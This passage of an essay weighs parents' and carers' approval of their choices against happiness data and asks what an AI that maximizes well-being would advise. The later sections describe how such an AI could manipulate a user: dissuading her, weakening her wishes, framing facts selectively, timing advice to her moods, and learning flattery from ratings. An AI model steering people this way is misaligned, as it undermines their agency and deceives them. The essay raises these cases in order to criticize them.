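No direct replication of Eibach and Mock's study of 80 parents seems to have been published. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, report a larger test of the theory behind it. Many laboratories repeated a classic experiment in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that people will move towards the essay's position if they felt free to refuse to write it, but the replication did not find this. Writing such an essay is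 very different from thinking about the cost of one's children, so Eibach and Mock could still be right, but their finding now has less support from other research.

Even if parents exaggerate, they may be exaggerating something true. A mother who is wrong that nothing is more rewarding than raising a child can still be right that she is glad she had hers. The experiments are a good reason to discount what parents say about the joys of parenthood just after being reminded how much children cost, but a weaker reason to dismiss a judgement they have held for ten years.

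### Learning to accept an unfair share

Before they choose, people can also adjust what they want to fit what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster explained these wants, called adaptive preferences, with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour.

The daughter whose brothers assumed she would do the caring may have such a preference. She looks after their father every day, her brothers visit at Christmas, and she says this suits her. If she had grown up in a family where sons nursed their parents too, she might find this arrangement outrageous. Her approval shows that she has got used to it, but not that it is fair or that she would have chosen it from a wider range of options.

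Something similar may happen to mothers. In *Parenthood linked to shifts in gender ideology, study finds*, the journalist Eric Dolan (2025) describes research in which women tended to move towards more traditional views of gender roles after having a child. The change was greater if their husbands already held such views and contributed more of the income. These wives may have had the least power to negotiate a different arrangement, so the pattern fits the idea that people come to approve of what they can't easily change. It also fits other explanations, such as husbands persuading their wives.

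But many women notice an unfair arrangement and keep objecting to it. In the German IVF study, mothers were more likely than childless women to say that they did much more than their fair share at home. Similarly, a daughter can do all the caring because her father needs somebody tonight, and still think that her brothers should help. In that case her preferences are sound, and she needs better options. Telling her that she has been conditioned to care would be wrong and insulting.

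One way to check for an adaptive preference is to change the options. If the brothers offered to take their father every other month and she was relieved, her earlier contentment was probably resignation. If she still wanted him with her, that would be some evidence that she values caring for him herself, though lifelong habit could also explain it. A preference that began with a lack of options can still have value, as when someone comes to love the violin because it was the only instrument in the house.

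Adaptation is just as much a problem for measures of happiness. Sen has long argued that people in bad circumstances learn to take pleasure in small things, so they can seem better off than they are. The daughter might rate her life 7.5 for the same reason she calls the arrangement fair. An adviser who dismisses her approval because she has adapted can't then treat her life satisfaction as a neutral check on that approval.

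### Parents who stop at one child

In a German study by Margolis and Myrskylä (2015), parents whose well-being fell further around the birth of their first child were less likely to have a second. This suggests that parents don't reliably persuade themselves that all is well, since a bad first year would then have little effect on what they did next.

This is useful evidence because a couple who would never say they regretted having their son can still decide not to have another child. That decision suggests they noticed the burdens of parenthood and took them into account, whatever they told their friends about its joys.

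The finding has other possible explanations. A difficult birth, a failing relationship or a lost job could make parents unhappy and also deter or prevent them from having another child. Parents who decide against a second child don't necessarily regret the first. They may think one child was worth a bad year but a second would not be worth another. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that parents can't see the downsides of having children.

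### When the choice changes the person choosing

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience raises a difficulty that would remain even if people never deceived themselves. The standard method in decision theory is to give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each option and pick the option with the highest total. If Paul is right that people can't know what being a parent is like until they are one, they can't give parenthood a value beforehand, so they can't use this method to decide whether to have a first child.

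Paul's claim that parenthood may change what people care about also makes parents' approval hard to interpret. Suppose a woman who loves her work rates a childless life 8 and a life with a child 5, but would come to rate them 4 and 9 if she had a child. She would be glad of her decision either way. Her approval would be sincere and well informed, but the decision itself would have produced it. So the fact that about nine in ten parents would have children again doesn't show that a childless couple should have a child, especially if most people who chose not to have children are also content with their choice.

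Several philosophers have replied that people can still choose rationally. Villiger describes an approach by Reuter and Messerli, who argue that the unknown experience often matters too little to change the decision. In their example, Mary has three criteria. Whether her partner wants a child counts for 40 percent, whether they can afford one for 35 percent, and what it would be like for her for 25 percent. Her partner does want a child, so having one scores 1 on the first criterion and staying childless scores 0. Their finances are stable but not great, so she gives both options 0.5 on the second. Leaving out the third criterion, the totals are:

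Having a child: 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575

Staying childless: 0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

In the worst case for parenthood, the experience of having a child scores 0 and the experience of staying childless scores 1. Mary's total score for staying childless then rises to 0.425, still below the 0.575 for having a child, so she can choose without knowing what being a parent would be like. When Reuter and Messerli asked people to weight six criteria for this decision, the experience itself got only 17 percent of the weight on average. They calculated that the experience would affect the choice in about 35 percent of cases.

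Villiger objects that the method works only because no experience can score below 0. If parenthood made Mary so miserable that it deserved a score of −3, the total for having a child would fall to −0.175, and staying childless would have the higher total even if it scored 0 for experience. Paul makes the same general point, that an extreme experience can outweigh everything else. Villiger also cites a later study suggesting that people gave the experience a low weight partly because they didn't know how to judge it. These objections are strong because people who worry about becoming parents often fear this kind of extreme outcome.

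According to Villiger, Antti Kauppinen thinks people should instead make such choices by asking how each option would fit into the story of their lives. A good choice pursues something valuable, builds on what the person has already done and is consistent with their commitments. Kauppinen also argues that how a life feels usually matters less than these things, and that people's feelings end up much the same in the long run whatever they choose, with some predictable exceptions.

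Neither argument convinces Villiger. He thinks that a couple who knew a child would make them extremely unhappy would probably not have one, however well it suited their story. The story may also come from other people, as when a culture teaches girls that only mothers are real women. And feelings don't always recover. He cites an analysis of German data in which 88.4 percent of parents had no long-term change in life satisfaction after a birth, but 7.2 percent had a lasting decline. A couple can't be sure in advance that they won't be in that second group.

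Kauppinen's approach is more persuasive in the case of the woman with the spare room. Looking after her father would continue a relationship that she already values. She can also predict life with him better than a couple can predict life with a child they haven't had yet, although dementia may change him in ways she doesn't expect. If she is unsure, he could stay for a month before she decides, a trial that isn't possible for a couple deciding whether to have a child.

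Villiger's own proposal relies on what people want. He thinks someone can rationally choose to become a parent if three conditions hold:

1. Her past experience shows that when she badly wanted some other life-changing thing and got it, she was usually glad.
2. Parents who wanted a child as she does report that being a parent has been good for them.
3. Apart from how it would feel, having a child is worth at least as much to her as the best alternative is overall.

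The first two conditions are meant to rule out a terrible experience, so that she can decide on the rest. For the second condition, Villiger cites a study by Su in which parents who had intended to have children were about as satisfied with their lives as childless people, while parents who had not intended to were less satisfied. This addresses a question the IVF studies left open. But if parents described their intentions only after having children, some unhappy parents may have misremembered them.

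Villiger also distinguishes wanting a child for its own sake from wanting one for some other reason. He looks at 13 mothers whose path to parenthood Donath describes in her study. Eleven of them had not wanted a child for its own sake when they became pregnant, or had not thought about it. One, Edith, had a place at medical school, but her husband threatened to divorce her if she took it up instead of having children, and she gave way. Donath interviewed only women who regretted becoming mothers, so their accounts can't show how often such decisions turn out badly. They do suggest that an adviser should ask why somebody wants a child, as well as how much.

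The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because most people in their thirties have made only a few life-changing decisions, and being glad to have moved abroad may be weak evidence that they would be glad to have a baby. Paul also worries that people who rely on others' reports are no longer making the decision as themselves. Villiger answers that his approach starts with the person's own desire and uses the reports only to check it. This seems right, since a woman who asks her sister what the first year was like is still making the decision herself.

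Parents' values may change less than Paul's argument suggests. *Mothers are less likely to endorse status-related life goals* (Ellwood, 2021) describes a study that followed people over time and found that their major life goals stayed fairly stable when they became parents. Women who later became mothers already cared less about status before the birth, so motherhood doesn't cause all of the difference between mothers and other women. Other changes are partly predictable. Villiger cites a study in which women, but not men, became more conservative after having a child, which a woman could take into account beforehand.

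But questions about life goals may miss the most important change, which is that a parent comes to love a new person. A mother might care about her career, friends and health as much as before, but also love a child who did not exist two years earlier, and that love makes it hard for her to wish she had chosen otherwise. Some parents, though, never come to approve of the person they have become. Loss of self was one of the main themes in the accounts of 38 regretful parents that Ivanski analysed.

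### Which endorsements deserve weight

An endorsement deserves more weight if the person knows what she is agreeing to. The woman should know how much life satisfaction daughters in her position tend to lose, and how long the loss lasts. She should also hear from people who made the same commitment and later gave it up. If Paul is right, a couple thinking about a first child can't fully know what they are agreeing to, but they can find out how parenthood has gone for people who wanted a child for similar reasons and had similar amounts of money and help.

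It also matters whether her answer is stable. If she wants her father at home after a pleasant Sunday lunch but not after he has kept her awake until four in the morning, neither answer means much by itself. She could put off the decision for a few weeks and see which answer lasts. Parents' approval of their choice years later is often very stable, but it is a better reason for them to go on being parents than for someone else to become one.

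Finally, a parent or carer must be able to refuse. Edith agreed to have children mostly because she feared a divorce. The woman with the spare room is freer to refuse if she can afford a good care home and her family would not shun her for using it. Feeling a duty to take him in doesn't remove her choice, because duty is one of her reasons for doing it, but a lack of money would.

Few real decisions fully pass all three tests, and many good parents and carers would fail at least one. If someone does fail, it usually makes sense to fix what is missing, for example by arranging a trial month or asking the brothers to help. It would not make sense to replace her judgement with her predicted life satisfaction, because the prediction may be wrong for her, and the same lack of options may have shaped her idea of a satisfying life.

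If she passes, the expected loss of half a point is no reason to think she has made a mistake, because she has taken it into account and thinks her father's company and comfort are worth more. But her endorsement covers only what she herself gives up. Her father might be safer or less lonely in the care home, and she could be wrong about that however carefully she has thought about her own sacrifice.

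## What an AI that maximizes subjective well-being would do

The woman with the spare room may still want her father at home after hearing the figures and thinking about them for weeks. An AI that maximizes subjective well-being would treat that wish only as evidence of how she will feel. Whether it steered her towards a care home would depend on whose well-being it added up, over how many years, and with which measure.

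### When the AI would discourage a commitment

Suppose the AI can predict everybody's well-being score for each year to come. It works out a total value for every action *a* that it could take, and chooses the action with the highest total:

*V*(*a*) = Σᵢ Σₜ δ^*t* × E[*w*ᵢₜ | *a*]

Here *w*ᵢₜ is the score of person *i* in year *t*, and E[*w*ᵢₜ | *a*] is the score the AI expects if it takes action *a*. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later years count less. If δ is 0.95, next year counts 95 percent as much as this year, and the year after that about 90 percent. The AI adds up the discounted scores until some horizon and ignores later years.

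A per-user maximizer includes only the person it serves in this sum. An aggregate maximizer includes everyone the action affects.

Let *d*ᵢₜ be the difference that a commitment would make to person *i* in year *t*, compared with the best alternative. The AI discourages the commitment if:

Σᵢ Σₜ δ^*t* × *d*ᵢₜ < 0

Any loss, however small, meets this condition. If taking her father in would lower the woman's well-being score by 0.01 points, which she would never notice, a per-user maximizer would still advise against it. A promise she once made to him would count only if breaking it changed her score.

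Many commitments cost something early and bring rewards later. Suppose one costs a person ℓ points a year for *m* years, then brings *g* points a year until the horizon at year *T*. Adding up the two series shows that a per-user maximizer discourages the commitment if:

ℓ × (1 − δ^*m*) > *g* × (δ^*m* − δ^*T*)

An AI that maximizes subjective well-being would be more likely to discourage people from having children if it discounted future well-being more heavily or considered a shorter period. Parents lose sleep at the start and may get company from their children forty years later.

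### A worked decision about a father

The numbers in this example are made up. Compared with a good care home, living together lowers the woman's life satisfaction by 0.3 points a year for four years and raises her father's by 0.5. Her 0.3-point loss already accounts for her pleasure in his company and the guilt she avoids. With δ at 0.95, the four years have a combined weight of 3.71.

| | Whose scores count | Change each year | Four-year total | Advice |
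|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user maximizer | Hers | −0.3 | −1.11 | Care home |
| Aggregate maximizer | Hers and her father's | +0.2 | +0.74 | Spare room |

If her father had his own per-user maximizer, it would advise him to move in with her, and perhaps to tell her how lonely he is. The two systems would then work against each other, even though she and her father love each other.

An aggregate maximizer would not always advise her to take in her father either. If the woman had a husband and a teenage son who would each lose 0.15 points, the sum would fall to −0.1 and the AI would recommend the care home. And if a stranger on the care home's waiting list would gain 0.6 points from her spare room, and she would lose as much as she would by housing her father, the AI would advise her to take in the stranger instead. In the first example, it gives the advice she hoped for because that raises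 the total, not because he is her father.

The choice of measure can also reverse the advice. Suppose the yearly changes are as follows:

| | Daughter | Father | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Experienced affect | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Meaning in life | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

A per-user maximizer would recommend the spare room if its developer had chosen meaning as the measure, and an aggregate maximizer would recommend the care home if its developer had chosen experienced affect. Because of his dementia, the father may soon be unable to answer questions about his life. If the system treats his missing answers as no change in his well-being, an aggregate maximizer will give the same advice as a per-user one.

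Suppose that caring for her father spares the woman some regret, so that for ten years after his death she rates her life 0.15 points higher than she otherwise would have. A per-user maximizer that looks five years ahead still advises against taking him in. One that looks 14 years ahead without discounting recommends taking him in, because the total gain of 1.5 points exceeds the total loss of 1.2. With a discount rate of a little over 3 percent a year, it would again advise against it.

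That later gain may not exist. Drabo and her colleagues found that some of the harm to carers continues after the caring ends. If that happened to this carer, looking further ahead would strengthen the case for the care home.

### Applying the objective to parenthood

The German IVF study's best estimates were a small gain in life satisfaction for mothers and a gain of 0.56 points for fathers. A system that maximizes expected well-being acts on its best estimate, however uncertain. With only these figures, a per-user maximizer would encourage both women and men who had sought IVF to have a child. An aggregate maximizer serving a couple would recommend having a child even if the woman stood to lose half a point a year, because the man's gain would be slightly larger.

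An AI that relied on different data would give different advice. *Mental health penalties of having a child*, a study of Chinese families, found that women's life satisfaction dropped after their first child and had not recovered ten years later, while men's hardly changed. A per-user maximizer that relied on this study would discourage women from having children and have little reason to advise men either way. But the study measures the drop from the year before the birth, when people in Germany and Britain were already happier than usual. If the same is true in China, the study may overstate the effect of having a child.

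The AI's advice would also depend on how many years it counted. *Outcome of Assisted Reproductive Technology (ART) and Subsequent Self-Reported Life Satisfaction* describes a postal survey that 505 of 987 former fertility patients answered. Women whose treatment had led to a birth were more satisfied with their lives than the others, especially in the first three years, but there was no such difference among women treated six to nine years earlier. An AI that counted only three years would find a clear benefit in having a child, but over twenty years the average yearly benefit might be so small that a slight later drop in satisfaction would change its advice.

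None of this shows what the AI should advise people who don't want children. Huebener and Odermatt argue that their findings are relevant to parents in general, because broken nights and childcare are much the same however a couple conceived. That is a fair point about the work of raising a child, but people who don't want children would feel differently from IVF patients, both with a child and without one.

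For example, a couple who never wanted a child might rate their lives 7.1 with one and 7.4 without. An AI that expected them to gain as much as IVF patients would push them to have a child, which would make them less happy by the AI's own measure. Data from fertility clinics can't correct this estimate, because people who don't want children don't go to them.

Some evidence suggests that it matters how many children people wanted. PsyPost's *Not having children isn't linked to lower happiness* describes research in which people with more children than they had wanted scored lower on life satisfaction, satisfaction with family life and emotional balance. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for income, employment and relationship status. But some unhappy parents may have decided only afterwards that they had wanted fewer children.

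All these figures leave out the child. Suppose the child would rate their life at 7 for 80 years. To count that, an aggregate maximizer needs a neutral score, at which a life is no better than never existing, and surveys don't provide one. If the neutral score is 2, the child adds 5 points a year, or 400 over a lifetime. If the mother's score were half a point lower for 20 years, that would subtract only 10. Discounting at 5 percent a year cuts the two totals to about 98 and 6, which leaves the advice unchanged.

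An AI that counted future children in this way would urge almost everyone to have a child, including people who dread parenthood, and would then recommend a second. But if the neutral score were 7.5, the same child would subtract 40 points and the AI would advise against having it. Philosophers disagree about whether creating a happy person benefits anyone, so a developer has to take a side.

### Four ways to raise the score

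So far the AI has only given advice, but the objective rewards any action that raises the score. Suppose a per-user maximizer expects the woman to rate her life as follows, again with made-up numbers:

| What the AI does | What happens | Her life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She takes her father in without help | 6.8 |
| Dissuades her | He goes into a care home and she feels guilty | 7.1 |
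| Relieves the cost | He lives with her and a sitter comes four nights a week | 7.2 |
| Takes over the care | He lives with her and a robot does most of the work | 7.3 |
| Changes her wish | He goes into a care home and she no longer minds | 7.4 |

The AI would choose the last of these. She would probably object to it more than to any of the others, but only beforehand.

Dissuasion is the easiest method to notice. If the AI tells her that daughters in her position usually become less satisfied, she can ask where the figures come from, or reply that her own satisfaction isn't the point. But once her father had moved in, doubts would only make her unhappier, so the AI would switch to telling her that she had done the right thing, whether or not that was true. If she approved of her decision a year later, nobody could tell how much of that approval came from the AI's influence.

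Easing the burden of care fits best with what she wants. Fetterolf et al. (2025) describe an 86-year-old woman, Mary, whose daughter works full time, does her shopping and visits every day, while a part-time paid carer helps in the mornings. An AI could help a family set up such an arrangement by finding the carer, filling in benefit claims and drawing up a rota. In Krämer and Bleidorn's data, the hours spent on care mattered most, so cutting them should help.

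Relief could help parents too, if Pollmann-Schult is right that having children raises life satisfaction but the time and money they take offset the gain. But it might not help all of them. The Institute for Family Studies' *How children affect parents' life satisfaction* reports that, after accounting for time and money, he found a positive effect for couples with a male breadwinner but not for couples who both had jobs. Divorced and widowed parents were still less satisfied than parents with a partner.

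A per-user maximizer would also stop supporting the woman's plan if another option gave her a higher expected rating. If the sitter could come only two nights a week and the woman's expected rating fell to 7.0, the AI would go back to recommending the care home.

### Handing the care to a machine

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that debates about care robots focus on the people who receive care and neglect what caring does for the carer. Voinea and Wangmo (2025), in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, describe two benefits she identifies. Caring well trains empathy, because carers have to recognize another person's pain, feel it and respond to it properly. It also teaches reciprocity, because people learn to care for those who once cared for them and come to expect that somebody will do the same for them in old age.

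A per-user maximizer would count this loss only if it lowered the woman's score. The loss might well raise her score, because she would probably sleep better if she became less sensitive to her father's distress.

One could reply that a woman on her fourth night of broken sleep caring for her father isn't learning empathy. Voinea and Wangmo cite research on "empathy fatigue", in which carers under heavy stress become less able to feel for the person they look after. A robot that lifted her father, or answered the same question for the twentieth time, might leave her with more patience for him. It also seems unfair to ask people to wear themselves out to improve their character, especially since much of this work falls to women who had little choice about it.

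The reply is convincing about lifting and night watches, and Vallor accepts that robots could help carers keep going. It is less convincing about company. Voinea and Wangmo describe a study in which family carers were glad to let a robot fetch things, check vital signs and provide entertainment, but disliked the idea of it touching their relative. An AI could ask the woman which tasks she wants to keep, but a maximizer would have no reason to respect her answer if her score would be higher without those tasks.

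Robots don't always save work. According to Voinea and Wangmo, James Wright observed robots in Japanese care homes and found that staff had to set up, move, clean and watch over them. A service robot called Hug reduced physical touch between staff and residents, and Paro, a robot seal, reduced their one-to-one time together. These were paid carers in institutions, so someone caring for a relative at home might fare better or worse. Tanqueray (2026), in *Reframing Robots for Care*, argues that predictions about AI in care tend to overlook family carers.

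Her father might also object, because even a robot that felt empathy would not be the daughter he has known for 41 years. *Care Norms and Carebots* (Revaluing Care) does not rule out robots that learn and reflect as they deal with people, but notes that most people doubt robots will ever feel empathy. *How concerned should we be about carebots?* (University of Oxford, 2025) accepts that a robot may be a good conversational partner, but warns that people could lose access to human support if policymakers treat technology as the answer to a shortage of carers.

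### Changing what people want

The woman is unhappy about the care home partly because she wants her father with her, so an AI could raise her score by weakening that wish. A survey of former fertility patients shows why this might look like good advice. The psychologist Sofia Gameiro and Dutch colleagues analysed questionnaires from 7,148 women who had started fertility treatment at 12 hospitals in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2000. Most of the women answered 11 to 17 years after their last treatment, Gameiro writes on OUPblog.

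Only 6 percent still wanted children or more children. Childless women who still wanted children were 2.8 times as likely to have clinically significant mental health problems as childless women who didn't. Mothers who still wanted more children were 1.5 times as likely to have such problems as other mothers, and they reported worse mental health than childless women who had accepted their situation.

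The survey doesn't show that the wish caused the problems. *Do children make you happier?* (Medical Xpress, 2014) points out that the researchers measured mental health only once. Depression may therefore have made it harder for some women to let go of the wish. A system that mistook this association for an effect could talk thousands of people out of wanting children without making any of them happier.

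Even if the wish did cause harm, the survey would not support removing it in advance. Gameiro describes letting go of an *unachievable* goal as necessary for well-being, and recommends that clinics offer a consultation at the end of treatment and psychological support to those who need it. The women in her survey had already tried to have a child. A maximizer would have a reason to act much earlier, since a woman who stops wanting a child at 30 avoids both the treatment and the disappointment. The woman with the spare room also differs from the women Gameiro surveyed, because she can still have what she wants.

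Help with letting go is also different when somebody asks for it. A patient who sees a counsellor because she can't stop grieving has decided she would like to want something else. If an assistant quietly encouraged the woman to take up hobbies until she thought less about her father, she would not have made that decision.

### How steering could go unnoticed

An AI could do much of this without saying anything false. It might tell the woman that "most daughters in your position become less satisfied", or that "most lose less than half a point out of ten". Both could be true, but they would leave her with different impressions. It could send her a list of good care homes and leave out the charity that provides night sitters. It could also wait to raise the subject until the morning after a bad night. She would have trouble detecting any of this from her own conversations, because she couldn't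 see what the AI would have told her if it had been steering her toward the opposite choice.

An assistant can steer people without anyone intending it to. Suppose a developer asks users to rate each conversation and trains the assistant to give more answers like those that score well. The woman already leans towards taking her father in, so she may give high ratings to an assistant that agrees with her, which would teach it to flatter her. If the developer instead asks users six months later how satisfied they are with their lives, those who became carers will tend to give lower scores, and training will favour answers that discourage people from becoming carers. Her father has no influence on the training in either case because he doesn't give ratings.

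Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, used simulations to show how small influences can build up. They began with an AI that only watched a person choose at random among four options with the same average reward, ranging from a certain reward of 1 to a 1 percent chance of 100. Although the person had no reason to prefer any option, lucky and unlucky runs led the AI to judge one best 31 percent of the time and another only 18 percent.

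Next they let the AI influence the person. It recommended whichever of four equally good options it judged most valuable and made that option slightly more attractive. This nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influences from the rest of the world. Without the AI, the person kept choosing all four options about equally often, but with it, one option displaced the others over 10,000 choices. The effect was weaker but did not disappear when the AI relied only on the person's original values.

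Such a small nudge matters because repeated nudges in the same direction add up. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically leave a net change roughly 100 times the size of one push. If 10,000 nudges are each 1/200 the size of a push, together they come to 50 times the size of one push, about half as much. Someone who consulted an assistant ten times a day would reach 10,000 exchanges in under three years.

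The simulated AI told the truth and had exact information about what the person valued, so honesty alone would not prevent the problem. But Mitelut and colleagues assumed that the nudges would last and that nothing would counteract them. The woman's friends may disagree with her assistant, and her father can tell her what he wants.

### What designers could do instead

One remedy is to limit how much an AI can influence people. When Mitelut and colleagues stopped their simulated AI from shifting any option's value beyond a fixed limit, the person kept choosing among several options. They call this result trivial, since the rule directly forbids the harm. The rule is much harder to apply in real life, because a developer has to decide what counts as influence. If the assistant tells the woman about a night sitter and she changes her mind, it has influenced her, but she would want it to. Rules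 about method are more practical. A developer could require the assistant to mention every main option and forbid it from choosing when to speak based on her mood, although a maximizer would still use whatever influence these rules allowed.

Another remedy is to give the AI a different goal, helping people do what they are trying to do. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, define assistance as enabling people to advance the plans and projects that matter to them, and treat unjustified paternalism as a moral failure. They object to representing a person's well-being as a single utility score, because this assumes that everything in a life can be measured on one scale and that any part can be traded for another. An assistant based on their definition would accept the woman's plan to have her father at home and would start looking for a sitter. It could still give her a happiness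 forecast if she wanted one.

This suits people who know what they want and had a fair chance to want something else. The daughter whose brothers left all the caring to her might ask only for help with doing it faster. London and Heidari partly address this problem, because they also think everyone has a right to a basic minimum in each important area of life. If her sleep or income fell below that minimum, the assistant would have a reason to bring it up even though she hadn't complained.

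Mitelut and colleagues see a deeper problem with serving people's intentions, which is that an AI can shape the intentions it then serves. If it succeeds whenever its user is content with the result, it does best with users who want simple things. "Find him a care home by Friday" is easier to achieve than "keep him calm and at home". They therefore want AI systems to protect people's agency as a separate goal. They measure it by adding up the values of the goals open to a person:

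*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + …

The value *f* of each goal depends on how much it would contribute to her long-term well-being and on whether she could achieve it. To judge an action, the AI adds up the values the goals would have afterwards. If the action would lower a goal's value, the AI multiplies the lowered value by a penalty factor, ζ, before adding it. It then adds a score for how well the action serves her intention, and picks the action with the highest total.

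Suppose keeping her job is worth 6 to the woman and having her father at home is worth 5, for a total of 11. An action would raise the first to 10 and cut the second to 2. The plain total rises to 12, which looks like an improvement. With ζ at 0.25, the 2 counts as only 0.5 and the total is 10.5, which is worse than doing nothing.

But the penalty has no effect when an action reduces a goal to zero, because it works by multiplying what is left of the goal. An action that raised the job to 12 and cut the other goal to 0 would score 12 with or without the penalty, which is higher than the score for doing nothing. Mitelut and colleagues introduced the penalty to prevent this kind of trade. Subtracting an amount that grows with the size of the drop in the goal would fix this.

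Their other simplification matters more for parents and carers. "For simplicity", they count only goals that promote well-being. They present their definition as broadly consistent with Sen's work, but it leaves out much of what he calls agency freedom, which includes the power to pursue aims at the expense of one's own well-being. If having her father at home would make the woman's own life go worse, that goal doesn't count, and an AI could remove it without penalty. A fuller version of the formula includes other people's goals, so her father's wish to live with her could count if living with her was good for him. But if he would do just as well in the care home, the formula would not protect her wish to look after him.

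Without the restriction, her goal would count, but somebody would have to decide how much each goal is worth. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to do more of this evaluation, because people can feel in control when they are not. They suggest that AI systems that chose people's goals for them might be safer than systems that served the goals people had chosen. An AI that evaluated goals could decide that the woman's spare room was an option not worth protecting.

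It would be simpler to let her decide which options to keep open, such as her job and her father's place on the care home's waiting list, and have the assistant warn her before she did anything that would close one. But this would protect only the options she had thought of. The assistant would still have to tell her about the others, and its choice of which to mention could influence what she wanted.

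## What present AI assistants advise about family obligations

No AI that purely maximizes happiness, like the one in these examples, is available yet. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train their assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, simply to raise users' well-being. Even so, tests suggest that assistants tend to favor individual choice when people ask about family obligations, though the size and cause of this tendency are uncertain.

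### What developers want their assistants to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, app developers give instructions within them, and users direct the model within whatever limits remain. OpenAI argues that if models obeyed only instructions they judged good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everybody.

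OpenAI also says there that it intends to optimize answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. "Benefit" could mean happiness or success at whatever the user is trying to do. The next version of the document supports the second reading.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its guidance around five values, none of which is the user's happiness. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation, and OpenAI explains it as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending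 to the circumstances of everyone affected, so an assistant advising a daughter about her father should consider him as well as her.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes at length a passage that comes close to the case of the woman with the spare room. In its example, a user might realize on reflection that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments". According to the passage, the model can raise such considerations but should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. The passage also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency.

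This is almost the opposite of a per-user maximizer, but it leaves the assistant a lot of discretion. The woman may be deeply committed to both her father and her job, and either the spare room or the care home could seem the harder choice in the moment. An assistant that reminded her of only one commitment would be steering her while appearing to help her reflect. This looks like a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples don't teach a model what to do in such cases because their answers are obvious.

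Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes at length the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and it plays a central part in Claude's training. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. Neither approach gives the model a happiness score to increase.

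Some smaller products do aim at well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial of the app Flourish among American college students. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, suggests ways of coping and writes a weekly report on the user's mood. Helping a student through exams is very different from advising her on whether to have a child, but an app that learned to improve its users' reported moods would come close to an AI that maximizes each user's happiness.

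Models also don't always behave as their developers intend. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic says that Claude's answers might not always live up to the constitution.

### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

The most relevant test is *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models now have successors. The questions came from imaginary users in ten countries, sometimes in English and sometimes in the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". The test produced 840 answers.

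Two other AI models then scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted a score for local values, taken from the World Values Survey and converted to the same scale. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini.

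Two of the dilemmas concern obligations to parents. In one, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, but their ageing parents need regular support that the younger siblings can't provide alone. The parents say they will be fine, though they are visibly struggling. In the other, a student is failing a degree that their parents chose and borrowed money to pay for, and wants to leave to pursue a passion.

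On both dilemmas about parents, the advice was more individualist than the survey figures, but by less than on the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, where the gaps ranged from 1.44 to 1.85. Jeripity Venkata's averages imply a mean gap of about 0.56 across the two parent dilemmas and three others, about therapy, a doctor's advice and a relative's wrongdoing. They also imply that the advice on each parent dilemma scored above 3.2, which is on the individualist side of balanced.

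The one exception among the topics was whether to challenge a manager's bad decision, where the models were 0.26 points less individualist than local values. The gap was close to zero when a religious festival clashed with a career opportunity.

Nigeria had the largest gap, with the models' advice 1.85 points more individualist than the survey figure. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist, by 0.43. Jeripity Venkata names India (0.82) alongside Nigeria as having the largest gaps, but the paper's own scores give gaps of nearly 1.2 for both Russia and China. Advice to Indian users averaged about 3.0, which is balanced, and counts as individualist only because the survey figure for India is so low.

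The survey figures are the weakest part of the study. The study compares the dilemma about ageing parents with a survey question about obedience, and the dilemma about the degree with a question about authority. But someone who thinks obedience is unimportant can still believe that children should look after their parents. Germany's figure for obedience is 5, the most individualist score possible, so no advice to a German about ageing parents could have counted as too individualist.

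There is also a problem with how the figures were calculated. Nigeria scores 1 and Japan scores 5 on attitudes to divorce. Jeripity Venkata says such values mean that the national average is at the very end of the survey's answer scale. That could happen only if every Nigerian respondent gave the most disapproving answer and every Japanese respondent the most approving. It seems more likely that the calculation stretched the figures so that countries near the extremes ended up at 1 and 5. If so, the figures show roughly how countries compare with one another, but subtracting them from the scores for advice doesn't show how far the advice departs from what local people think.

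This casts particular doubt on the result for Japan, from which Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of a group-minded country. On four of the ten dilemmas, Japan's survey figure is 5, the most individualist score possible, so any lower answer from a model would count as too collectivist.

The scores for the advice don't depend on the survey, and their average of about 3.8 still suggests an individualist lean. But the two AI judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58, and they may share the lean of the models they judged. Jeripity Venkata recommends checking their scores against scores given by people from each country.

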